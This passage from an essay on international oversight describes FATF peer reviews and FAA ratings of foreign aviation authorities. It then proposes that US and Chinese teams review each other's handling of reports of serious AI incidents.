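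Some international bodies do check enforcement, however. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, sends assessors from other countries to review each member. They examine whether the member has the required laws and, separately, whether those laws work, using figures on investigations, prosecutions and confiscated money as well as interviews with officials and banks. Its review of the United States was published in 2016 and its review of China in 2019. The assessors criticised the United States for failing to collect information on who really owned companies, and China for fines that were too low for the size of its financial sector. Both governments let foreigners publish these judgements of how they applied their own laws.

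Aviation oversight is a narrower model. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' aviation authorities on whether they supervise airlines to international standards, and does not rate the airlines. If an authority fails, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States.

These reviews depend on a common standard and on a penalty that matters, such as lost flights or more expensive banking, and AI has neither. They are also slow. Years pass between a country's money-laundering reviews, and a laboratory would replace its models many times in that period. But reviewers could begin without a standard for all of AI. Both countries already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, though they define the incidents very differently. A small team from each side could ask how many reports arrived in the past year, how many were late, and what officials did about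 the late ones.
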